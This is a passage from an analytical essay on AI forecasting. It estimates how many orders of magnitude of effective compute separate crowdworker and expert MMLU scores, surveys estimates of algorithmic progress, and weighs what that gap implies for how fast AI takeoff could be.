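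Human exams are also an imperfect way to rank models because questions that are easy for people aren't always easy for models. Son and colleagues note that GPT-3 scored 35.0% in College Mathematics on MMLU but only 29.9% in Elementary Mathematics. A scale based on what people find difficult may therefore be in the wrong order for models, as well as unevenly spaced.

Temperature once posed a similar problem, because a thermometer showed only how much a liquid expanded until a theory connected that expansion to heat. No comparable theory exists for intelligence. This undermines any claim, based on a particular graph, that AI is improving at a constant or accelerating rate, because stretching the vertical axis unevenly could change the shape of the curve without changing the order of the models.

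The number of OOMs of compute between two human scores depends less on the scale, because stretching the vertical axis doesn't change how much compute it takes to reach each score. The scale matters only when no model has exactly the right score and we have to interpolate or extrapolate. On MMLU, a straight line gave 2.4 OOMs and an S-curve gave 2.7.

### The average on the compute axis

An average candidate seems to answer about 67% of bar exam questions correctly, and the average on the Korean exams is 62.6%. For the medical licensing exam, the estimated average is 67% or 74%, depending on which of the two invented spreads considered earlier is used. None of these people took MMLU, so the figures give only a plausible range for an average test-taker's MMLU score.

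| Assumed average on MMLU | OOMs above crowdworkers | OOMs below the expert estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 67% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 74% | 1.8 | 0.9 |

These distances come from the S-curve through GPT-3 and GPT-4. The average test-taker's score of 67%, a little below GPT-3.5's MMLU score, corresponds to about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. More than half of the distance from crowdworkers to experts would then lie between crowdworkers, who haven't studied the subjects, and average test-takers, who have.

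Greenblatt's rate of one SD per OOM gives a somewhat longer distance from the average test-taker to the expert. The 95th percentile is 1.64 SDs above the average, which takes 1.6 OOMs of effective compute. On AGIEval, the top 1% score 24 points above the average, and GPT-4 scored 15 points above ChatGPT. If 1 to 1.5 OOMs separate those models, 24 points correspond to 1.6 to 2.4 OOMs. This assumes that scores rise at a steady rate up to 91%, though they would probably flatten there.

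The compute at which models match the average test-taker is less certain than these distances. If GPT-3.5 was trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, a straight line between their multiple-choice scores on the bar exam puts the average candidate at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the MMLU figure. On AGIEval as a whole, GPT-4 scored below the average test-taker.

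## How better algorithms change the count

GPT-4 used 1.8 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-3, but that figure doesn't include the part of the improvement that came from better methods. The effect of methods is easiest to see by comparing two models trained with the same amount of compute.

### Chinchilla and Gopher

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained both Gopher and its successor Chinchilla with about 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, a little less than twice GPT-3's compute. Given five solved examples, Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU and Chinchilla scored 67.6%. The models differ mainly in how DeepMind divided the compute between model size and training data. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

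Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 smaller models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make both the model and its training text about 3.2 times larger. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, for runs of every length. This made short runs look worse than they needed to and distorted the trade-off between size and data.

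Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and worse in four. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023, but Chinchilla passed 63.4% in 2022.

The new split accounts for only part of the 7.6-point gain. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the rule for updating parameters, adjusted the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and sampled the parts of the same text collection in different proportions.

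Gopher scored 16 points higher than GPT-3 with only 0.26 orders of magnitude more compute. At the 20 to 25 points per order of magnitude typical of the older Llama models, that much compute would add about six points. How compute was split between model size and training data can't explain the rest, since both models trained on 300 billion tokens. Better training text is a plausible explanation, because DeepMind built its own collection.

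### The compute-equivalent gain

We can express the value of a better method as an amount of compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model that has the improvement and the same training compute.
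3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the improvement would need to match that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the improved model does as well as an ordinary model with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

For Chinchilla, C is 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP and C′ is the compute that Gopher's recipe would have needed to score 67.6%. The S-curve through GPT-3 and GPT-4 suggests that C′ is 1.9 times C, and a slope of 20 points per OOM suggests 2.4 times. The gain is therefore about 2 times, or 0.3 to 0.4 OOMs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a gain of 2 to 4 times for the new split between parameters and data alone, based on loss instead of exam scores.

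The same improvement can help much more on some tasks than on others. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a model on human examples and preferences improves instruction following as much as multiplying training compute by more than 3,900, but gives no gain on many standard language tests. Prompting a model to reason step by step helps on many tests as much as multiplying training compute by more than nine, but each answer then takes about ten times as much computation. Many of their figures are lower bounds because the team relied on other researchers' published scores.

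### GPT-3 to GPT-4 in effective compute

Suppose that better methods make each FLOP three times as productive every year. The GPT-3 and GPT-4 papers appeared almost three years apart, but OpenAI had to choose GPT-4's methods before training it, so 2.5 years is a reasonable interval. The gain from better methods is then

3^2.5 ≈ 16, and log 16 ≈ 1.2 OOMs.

Adding this to the 1.8 OOMs of physical compute gives 3.0 OOMs of effective compute. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much physical compute as GPT-3, but about 1,000 times as much effective compute.

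The distance from the crowdworkers' 34.5% to the expert estimate of 89.8% grows in the same proportion, to 3.9 OOMs if accuracy rises in a straight line and 4.4 if it follows the S-curve.

With training methods held nearly fixed, the Llama models give a count of 3.7 OOMs from crowdworkers to experts, which is close to the new figures. Their slopes can also be used to estimate the yearly gain from better methods. On those slopes, going from GPT-3's score to GPT-4's takes about 2.75 OOMs, 0.9 more than the difference in physical compute between the two models. If better methods supplied that 0.9 over 2.5 years, they were equivalent to multiplying compute by about 2.4 a year. This estimate is uncertain because GPT-4's compute and the shallow slope of Llama 3.1 are both uncertain.

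The next table repeats the calculation for other yearly gains, which come from the studies discussed below.

| Yearly gain from better methods | GPT-3 to GPT-4 (effective OOMs) | Crowdworkers to experts (effective OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| 2.1 times | 2.6 | 3.4 to 3.8 |
| 3 times | 3.0 | 3.9 to 4.4 |
| 6 times | 3.8 | 4.9 to 5.5 |
| 16 times | 4.8 | 6.3 to 7.0 |
| 60 times | 6.3 | 8.2 to 9.1 |

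The count depends most on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Raising that rate from 3 to 16 times a year adds 1.8 orders of magnitude to the distance between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4's training compute spans 0.7.

### Where the rates come from

The figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which analyses 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It measures performance by how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The researchers let each parameter and token become more effective every year and looked for the rate that best fitted the models' results.

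"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Developers introduced new methods while also increasing compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The estimate also can't be split between better algorithms and better data, and it excludes everything developers do after the main training run, such as fine-tuning.

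Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. No single test covers both the weakest and the strongest models, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, including MMLU. Their statistical model gives each AI model one number for capability and each test one for difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the predicted score rises along an S-curve as capability increases. This puts models on the same scale even if they have no tests in common.

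They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of methods with the formula

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k measures how much capability rises with compute and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models within the three Llama families. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units of capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.30 units a year, so a year of better methods was worth

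10^(0.30 / 0.39) ≈ 6 times the compute.

The range around this figure is 1 to 50, mostly because the three families give different values of k. Llama 1 implies a fivefold gain per year, Llama 2 a fourfold gain, and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain. If capability rises slowly with compute, as in Llama 3.1, the formula attributes more of the progress to methods.

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. They believed Meta hadn't trained the smaller models on a larger one's output. But the 405B model helped the smaller ones during chatbot training, which would make the gain from methods look too large. I therefore put more weight on the 4 and 5 from the older families, which are within the interval from text prediction.

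Following the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate from 6 to 9. Estimating k from all models with known compute lowers the central estimate to between 2.7 and 3.5. This approach underestimates progress because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and fitting a line through all of them attributes the gains from both to compute.

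Agreement between published rates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates of about 3 or 4 times a year measure different things, since two are about training and the third is about the cost of running a model. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

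### Catch-up progress and the estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

Estimated rates are much higher for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can train a small model on a larger model's answers and already know that the level can be reached.

To estimate how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a level of capability, we find the first model that reached that level, then list each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models is the yearly rate. Ho and colleagues did this for narrow bands of capability and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They consider these results less reliable than their main estimate.

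A larger calculation of this kind covers models from March 2023 to September 2025. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten tests. Across capability levels, the training compute needed to reach a given level falls by a median factor of 16 a year. A weighted average gives a factor of 57, usually rounded to 60, but the weights are subjective. The factors for individual levels range from 2 to about 30,000 a year.

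One pair of Alibaba models illustrates such a rate. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23, or one-eleventh as much, and scored higher on the index when it wrote out its reasoning. However, it produced about 60 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, so extra computation during answering offsets part of the reduction in training compute.

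The method is also sensitive to unusual models. If a developer wastes compute on the first model to reach a level, the next one makes progress look very fast. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Carelessly extrapolating from that month to a year would give a gain of 5^12, or 244 million times. Errors in the compute estimates matter too, because a model whose compute is underestimated is especially likely to appear on the list. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which critics suspected were responsible for the high rates, only lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16.

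A more basic objection is that newer models have had more training on the test task. A model from early 2023 had little or no training in using software tools, so an index with many tool-use tasks makes later models look far more efficient. I would not use the rates of 16 or 60 times a year to recalculate the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, because they include reasoning models and small models trained on larger ones' output, most of which came after GPT-4.

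### Gains that depend on scale

A single yearly rate ignores the scale of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured the effect of scale by comparing transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and the other models discussed here, with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

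The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla split cuts it by another 3.7, and the other improvements they counted cut it by 2.6. Together, these cut compute by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* extrapolated its yearly rate of 2.8 to get a factor of 22,000. In small training runs, the total gain is less than a factor of 100.

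The 3,360 figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM plausibly does grow with scale, and this makes any yearly rate of improvement depend on the baseline. If a developer trained ever larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the method, the models would become 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM. Their yearly gain relative to an ordinary transformer would be zero, because they would always be twice as efficient.

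The largest saving came from the transformer, which GPT-3 already used, so it can't be part of the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A rough estimate can therefore include only later improvements. The Chinchilla split contributes a factor of 3.7, and a mixture-of-experts design contributes a factor of 2 if the rumours that GPT-4 uses one are true. Together they give 7.4, or 0.9 OOMs. Better data might contribute up to another factor of three, which would raise the total to 22, or 1.3 OOMs. The 1.2 OOMs assumed earlier are within this range, although multiplying separate gains can overstate their combined effect. In the experiments, multiplying predicted a combined gain of 21.7, but the actual gain was 7.9.

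Better data may well account for the largest part of recent progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found that modernising a 2019 model helped less than replacing its training text, a small collection of web pages linked from Reddit, with a modern filtered collection.

### The falling compute cost of a fixed score

As methods improve, the compute needed for a given MMLU score falls. The next table shows the least compute that reached about 35%, 60% and 85% by the end of each year, among the base models and chatbots discussed so far. A model counts as reaching one of these scores if it fell no more than two points short.

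| By the end of | About 35% | About 60% | About 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, 43.9%) | None | None |
| 2021 | No change | 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP (Gopher, 60.0%) | None |
| 2022 | No change | 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP (Chinchilla, 67.6%) | None |
| 2023 | 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP (Llama 1 7B, 35.1%) | 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP (Llama 2 34B, 62.6%) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4, 86.4%) |
| 2024 | No change | No change | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP (Llama 3.1 70B, 83.6%) |

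The compute needed to score about 35% fell by a factor of eight, but this exaggerates the improvement because GPT-3 scored well above 35%. Llama 1 13B is a fairer comparison. It scored 46.9%, three points more than GPT-3, with a quarter of the compute. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year, clearly less than 3.

At 60%, the entries understate the improvement because Chinchilla scored above that level. A smaller model trained the same way could probably have reached 60% with about half the compute. At 85%, compute fell by a factor of about three in little more than a year, but Llama 3.1 70B scored nearly three points lower than GPT-4 and benefited from compute spent on a larger model.

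The table also shows that a rate of 16 times a year is too high for this exam between 2020 and 2023. At that rate, a model could have matched GPT-3 by the end of 2022 with about 3 × 10^20 FLOP of training compute, slightly more than the smallest GPT-3 model used. The Llama models that matched GPT-3 in 2023 used more than 200 times that 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

Fine-tuning on other question sets had a larger effect than three years of general progress. UnifiedQA had already matched GPT-3 in 2020 with less compute than any later model in the table. If we include it, the crowdworkers' 34.5% corresponds to anywhere from about 7 × 10^20 to 8 × 10^22 FLOP of physical compute, a range of two orders of magnitude. Some of the apparent gains in newer models may also come from training on exam-style questions, since *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) says Qwen3 was trained on vast numbers of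 artificial multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge.

### When to use each count

Physical compute is the right measure for questions about what developers did or paid, because it determines how many chips a training run needs and for how long.

Effective compute is the right measure of how far apart two levels of performance are. If OpenAI had kept GPT-3's methods, it would have needed about 1,000 times GPT-3's compute to match GPT-4, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This is an estimate, since nobody trained such a model, and it would be higher if the newer methods help large runs most. A developer who wants to go from crowdworker to expert level without waiting for new methods needs about 4 OOMs more physical compute, but one who can wait needs less.

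The difference between the two counts matters for rules based on compute. The European Commission sets its threshold for general-purpose models in physical compute, so GPT-3 is above it and Llama 1 13B is below it, even though Llama 1 13B scored higher on MMLU.

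## Does a small exam gap imply a fast takeoff?

About 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute separate the crowdworkers' MMLU score from the expert estimate, and developers covered most of that distance between 2020 and 2023. It is tempting to infer that AI will cross the human range just as quickly in everything else. The argument has four premises:

1. Exam scores span the range of human ability.
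2. Only a few OOMs of compute separate the bottom of that range from the top.
3. The distance is about the same for general ability, the kind people use in research, business and government.
4. Effective compute will keep growing as fast as it does now, or faster.

If all four are true, AI will go from the level of weak human performers to that of the best within a few years at most, and people will have little time to react.

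MMLU-style exams cover only the middle of the range of human ability. MMLU's crowdworkers were ordinary adults, so their scores don't mark the bottom of that range, and the expert estimate mostly describes strong exam candidates. A multiple-choice exam can only contain questions that someone has already answered, so it can't distinguish a good physicist from one who could have discovered general relativity. Anyone who infers a fast takeoff from a small exam gap therefore has to assume that the gaps below and above this middle range are small too.

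### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* that the whole range of human intelligence is short. He illustrated this with two diagrams. The first shows how people usually think of intelligence, as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. In the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. Yudkowsky reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ at most in minor genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from either.

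*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports Nick Bostrom's suggestion in *Superintelligence* that the difference between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence.

Neither comparison includes a length of time. Yudkowsky's essay is about distance between brain designs, and Bostrom treats speed separately. In his formula, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, so even a short distance takes a long time to cross if each step is hard. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, some people also assume that getting from the village idiot to Einstein takes little development effort, so they expect progress around human level to seem very fast to people, for whom the distance looks large.

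MMLU can't test Yudkowsky's comparison directly, because it measures the gap between two groups of people but not the gap between people and animals. A chimpanzee and a mouse would both score about 25% by answering at random.

Brain size offers a rough comparison. In his report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson cites data suggesting that a 10% larger brain adds about 5 IQ points. Suppose the village idiot has an IQ of 70 and Einstein 160 (both figures are invented). The 90-point difference then corresponds to 18 successive 10% increases, which multiply brain size by 5.6, or 0.75 OOMs. If training compute has to grow as the square of model size, that is 1.5 OOMs of compute. The exam gap of about 4 effective OOMs is more than twice as large, even though it covers less of the human range, probably because it includes years of study as well as differences between brains.

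The opposing case, that the human range is wide, starts from skilled activities. In chess, a player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's should score ten times as much as the opponent over many games. A beginner is rated about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200, and the highest rating on record is 2882. The average player should therefore outscore the beginner by 56 to 1, while the record holder should outscore the average player by about 2,900 to 1. By this measure, average players are much closer to beginners than to the best players. Mathematical research is another example, since most people can't contribute to it at all.

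Some of this evidence is circular. The average person can't solve a major open problem in mathematics, but almost no one else can either, because a problem that many people could solve wouldn't stay open. Such problems would be at the top of human ability no matter how narrow the range was.

Practice is another complication. A thousand years ago most people couldn't read or do written arithmetic, and schooling changed that without changing their brains. On abilities that have a natural unit, such as running speed, the psychologist David Wechsler found in 1935 that the best person in a thousand is often only two or three times as good as the worst. However, researchers in the 1960s counted the trials needed to learn to pick the odd object out of a set, and monkeys needed 1,470, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human learners 138. The gap between the children and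 the best learners is nearly as large as the gap between the children and the monkeys.

So the human range is narrow in basic capacities but wide in what people can do after years of training. AI has to acquire the results of that training to do a professional's work, so the wider range seems more relevant to takeoff. Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He also points out that this took about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history.

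### From OOMs to years

To convert the exam gap into time, we divide it by the speed at which effective compute grows. In the Redwood Research essay discussed earlier, Ryan Greenblatt puts overall AI progress at about 15 times more effective compute a year, or 1.2 OOMs. At that speed, 4 OOMs take

4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3 years.

Greenblatt also guesses how fast progress would become once AI fully automates AI research. He defines full automation as the point when an AI company could remove all but five or ten of the people working on research and slow its progress by less than 5%. His median guess, which he presents as speculative, is 6 OOMs of progress in the following year. At a steady pace, 4 OOMs would take about 8 months.

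The next table adds two slower speeds. Davidson's comes from a simple calculation that leaves out any help from AI in research. Epoch AI's combines growth in physical training compute, which it estimates at four to five times a year, with threefold yearly gains from better algorithms.

| Source of the speed | OOMs a year | Time to add 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, human effort only | 0.5 | 8 years |
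| Epoch AI's trends | 1.1 | 3.7 years |
| Greenblatt, current progress | 1.2 | 3.3 years |
| Greenblatt, first year after full automation | 6 | 8 months |

The 4-OOM gap in this calculation depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, as the previous section explained. But an error in that rate hardly changes the number of years, because it raises or lowers both the gap and the growth rate. With no algorithmic progress, the exam gap is 2.4 to 2.7 OOMs and compute grows by about 0.65 OOMs a year, which gives 3.7 to 4.1 years. If algorithms improve 16-fold a year, the gap is 6.3 to 7.0 OOMs and the combined growth from compute and algorithms is about 1.9 OOMs a year, which gives 3.4 to 3.8 years.

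Converting orders of magnitude of training compute to years mostly reproduces the time that models took to cross the range. Three and a half years passed between GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra, the first model for which a developer claimed an expert-level MMLU score. The conversion therefore adds little to the historical record unless the speed changes.

Greenblatt's 8-month figure is the most dramatic in the table, but it applies only after AI has matched top researchers at AI research. By then, AI would already have crossed most of the human range in that field at the earlier rate. The faster rate could still shorten the crossing in fields where AI was further behind. AI could also speed up research before fully automating it, and Greenblatt thinks the speedup might be substantial.

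### Will effective compute keep growing this fast?

Greenblatt's faster rate depends on AI doing much of the research. Better algorithms may also give larger gains in larger training runs, as transformers seem to over LSTMs. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report calculates that this effect, which a fixed efficiency multiplier leaves out, adds up to a factor of about 150 between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP.

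Limits on money and chips would slow a takeoff. Developers can increase training compute quickly while their largest runs use a small share of the world's AI chips, but they can't increase that share indefinitely. In Davidson's calculation, this limit reduces the speed from 0.7 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At recent growth rates, a leading developer would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for each new generation of models after about 2030. Investors would probably fund this only if they expected enormous returns.

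More research effort may also bring less progress than expected. Brundage reviews several doubts of this kind about Bostrom's argument. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found surprisingly little evidence that more funding reliably makes a technology improve faster. The economist Robin Hanson argues that innovations come from many places, so a single project is unlikely to get far ahead of the others. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggests that the difficulty of problems may grow exponentially and stop AI at a limit that people also face.

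Even 3.3 years would not be a fast takeoff by every definition. When Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff in 2008, he meant weeks or hours, and he expected AI to end up far above human level. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, a definition quoted in the *Takeoff speeds report*. The rapid rise in MMLU scores is compatible with either kind of takeoff, because the exam doesn't measure economic output.

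### Chess, Go and ImageNet

If the human range were similarly wide for all abilities, AI should have crossed it in a similar time in other fields, at least where effective compute grew at a similar speed. AI Impacts has dated several of these crossings.

| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the highest human rating | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987, beginner | 2017, best in the world | Over 30 years |
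| ImageNet | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 years |

The chess figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The start date is uncertain because it rests on an unsourced graph that gives a 1957 program a rating of about 800. The end date is better documented, as the program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, above both Garry Kasparov's 2851 and the later human record. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) gives about four decades, ending when programs passed Kasparov, who had lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Winning one match doesn't prove a program is stronger overall, so 2006 is the safer date.

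The best rating for a chess program rose from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or about 43 points a year. It then rose to 3558 by 2020, or about 47 points a year. Progress therefore didn't speed up noticeably after programs left the human range. The comparison is rough, because ratings from games between programs may not match ratings from games between people.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the end of this crossing to May 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. A version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke. The start of the crossing is unclear because early programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

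How fast Go programs seem to have crossed the human range depends heavily on the starting point. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that programs took about twenty years to go from losing to children with a large head start to beating the best players, but only six months to go from never having won a professional game to beating Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. The crossing therefore looks very fast if measured from late 2015, but slow with a jump at the end if measured from the 1980s.

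ImageNet, a test of recognising what a photograph shows, has the shortest crossing but also the least reliable human scores. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the lower level at the median of five people, the researchers and some friends, who scored between 74% and 89% with no time limit. The upper level is the 5.1% error rate of one person, who practised on several hundred images before being tested on 1,500. A model passed that level in 2015 with a 4.5% error rate, but the 0.6-point difference is smaller than the human result's sampling error of about 1.1 points either way. Hardly anyone trains seriously to classify photographs, so the best possible human score may be higher.

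MMLU's crossing time is close to ImageNet's and far from those of the two games. This is evidence against a single compute distance for all abilities, but crossing time also depends on how fast compute grew. If the compute available to chess programs doubled every two years, it grew by 7.4 OOMs in 49 years, before any gain from better algorithms. At 1.2 OOMs a year, developers would add 7.4 OOMs in about six years. (Chess programs mostly spent this compute on choosing moves instead of training, so this is only an illustration.) The long crossing in chess may therefore be due as much to slow growth in compute as to a large distance. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that 4 OOMs would be enough for every ability.

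### GPT-4 on exams and on longer tasks

GPT-4 is a more direct test, because its results on different tasks all come from the same training compute. It came close to the expert estimate on MMLU. If exam scores were a good guide to general ability, GPT-4 should have been able to do much of a professional's work.

METR, a research group that measures how well AI systems work on their own, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR puts GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes. Professionals have to complete much longer tasks than that, and more reliably, to keep their jobs.

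In the same METR table, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes, about 90 times GPT-4's. MMLU scores could reflect almost none of that improvement, because GPT-4 was already within about ten points of the highest score possible without cheating. Most of the progress on longer tasks came after models had crossed nearly all of the exam range.

Models may have done well on exams before longer tasks because exam questions are short and self-contained, and their answers often appear somewhere in the training text. A model can therefore make up for weaker reasoning with the many facts it has learned. A task that takes a person several hours requires planning, noticing mistakes and recovering from them, and ordinary web text contains fewer examples of that process than of its results. This explanation is plausible but unproven. It also fits GPT-4's AGIEval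 results, which were much better in SAT mathematics than in Gaokao physics.

These uneven results also give a reason to doubt that there is a single human range. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that talk of intelligence growing exponentially assumes that we can rank all intelligences in one order. If one system is better at law and worse at physics than another, the exams don't determine which is more intelligent unless someone decides how much each ability matters.

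### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Davidson counts tasks instead of ranking minds. His effective FLOP gap is the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks, divided by the amount needed for AI that can readily perform 20% of them, with tasks weighted by economic value as before. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year and would profit from doing so.

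His best guess is 4 OOMs, but he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The evidence in the Open Philanthropy report points in several directions:

| Evidence | Suggested gap |
|---|---|
| Limits on current AI and on the compute needed for all tasks | Less than about 9 OOMs |
| How AI improves with training compute | About 5 OOMs |
| How people and animals differ with brain size | About 2 OOMs |
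| Practical difficulties of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs |
| Overall | About 4 OOMs, from 1 to 8 |

Two of Davidson's guesses set the upper limit on the compute gap between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. His median guess is that performing all of them would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He also doubts that 10^27 FLOP, about 300 times the largest training run when he wrote, would be enough for 20%. If both guesses are right, the gap is less than 9 orders of magnitude.

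The estimate from AI progress starts with OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, or 2.5 OOMs. After comparing what the two models can do, Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, or 5 OOMs.

The brain-size estimate extends the same data as before to a brain ten times as large. At 5 IQ points for each 10% increase in size, that would add about 120 points, which Davidson thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training compute (2 orders of magnitude). He calls this a heroic extrapolation. The estimate also doesn't account for AI being much better than people at some tasks while failing at others, which would widen the gap by letting quite limited systems automate part of the economy early.

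Practical difficulties in adopting AI can shorten takeoff. If a company must reorganise a whole job before AI can take over any of it, AI may not be useful until it is almost good enough to do the entire job. AI would then automate the first 20% of tasks late, shortly before the rest.

Horizon length is how long a model must work before it gets feedback on its performance. If AI can learn 20% of tasks from ten-second examples but needs month-long examples for the rest, each of the longer examples takes about 5 orders of magnitude more compute. GPT-4 has high exam scores and a horizon of 3.5 minutes, which makes this part of the table look more relevant than the brain-size estimate.

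Davidson then converts the gap to time in stages:

| Calculation | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| 4 OOMs at an average of 0.5 a year | 8 years |
| With more of the bottlenecks on human investment | About 12 years |
| With AI helping to automate research and the economy | About 5 years |
| Median over many runs with varied inputs | About 3 years |

AI's own contribution to research cuts the time from 12 years to 5. The median over many runs is lower, partly because the gap can't be large in runs where all cognitive tasks need little compute. The runs also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work. One run in ten gives less than 0.8 years, and one in ten gives more than 12.5.

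Davidson's best guess for his gap is almost equal to the exam gap in effective compute, but this is a coincidence. On MMLU, the questions stay the same while the human standard rises from crowdworkers to experts, whereas in Davidson's gap the standard stays at the level of a human professional and the set of tasks grows. Both numbers also depend on assumptions that could change either one by several orders of magnitude, so it isn't surprising that they can be made to agree.

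The two intervals don't overlap in effective compute. Davidson's takeoff begins when AI can perform 20% of tasks, which in his main scenario takes 10^32 effective FLOP, measured in 2020 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, GPT-4's training run amounts to about 3 × 10^26 on the same measure. GPT-4 therefore came close to the expert estimate on MMLU about 5.5 OOMs before the start of Davidson's takeoff.

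### The gap between easy and hard tasks

The reviewer of Davidson's report objects to using evidence about the human range in a single field to predict takeoff speed. The gap that matters for takeoff is between the useful tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest. AI had already passed through the whole human range in some fields when it had barely entered it in others, so the width of the range in one field is weak evidence about the distance between fields.

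The reviewer adapts the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of AI capability as water rising over a landscape. Each place on the map is a kind of intellectual work, its area is the size of the market, and its height is how hard the work is for AI compared with people who can earn a living from it. The effective FLOP gap is the difference in height between the lowest and highest points. An exam score measures how the water rises at one place on the map.

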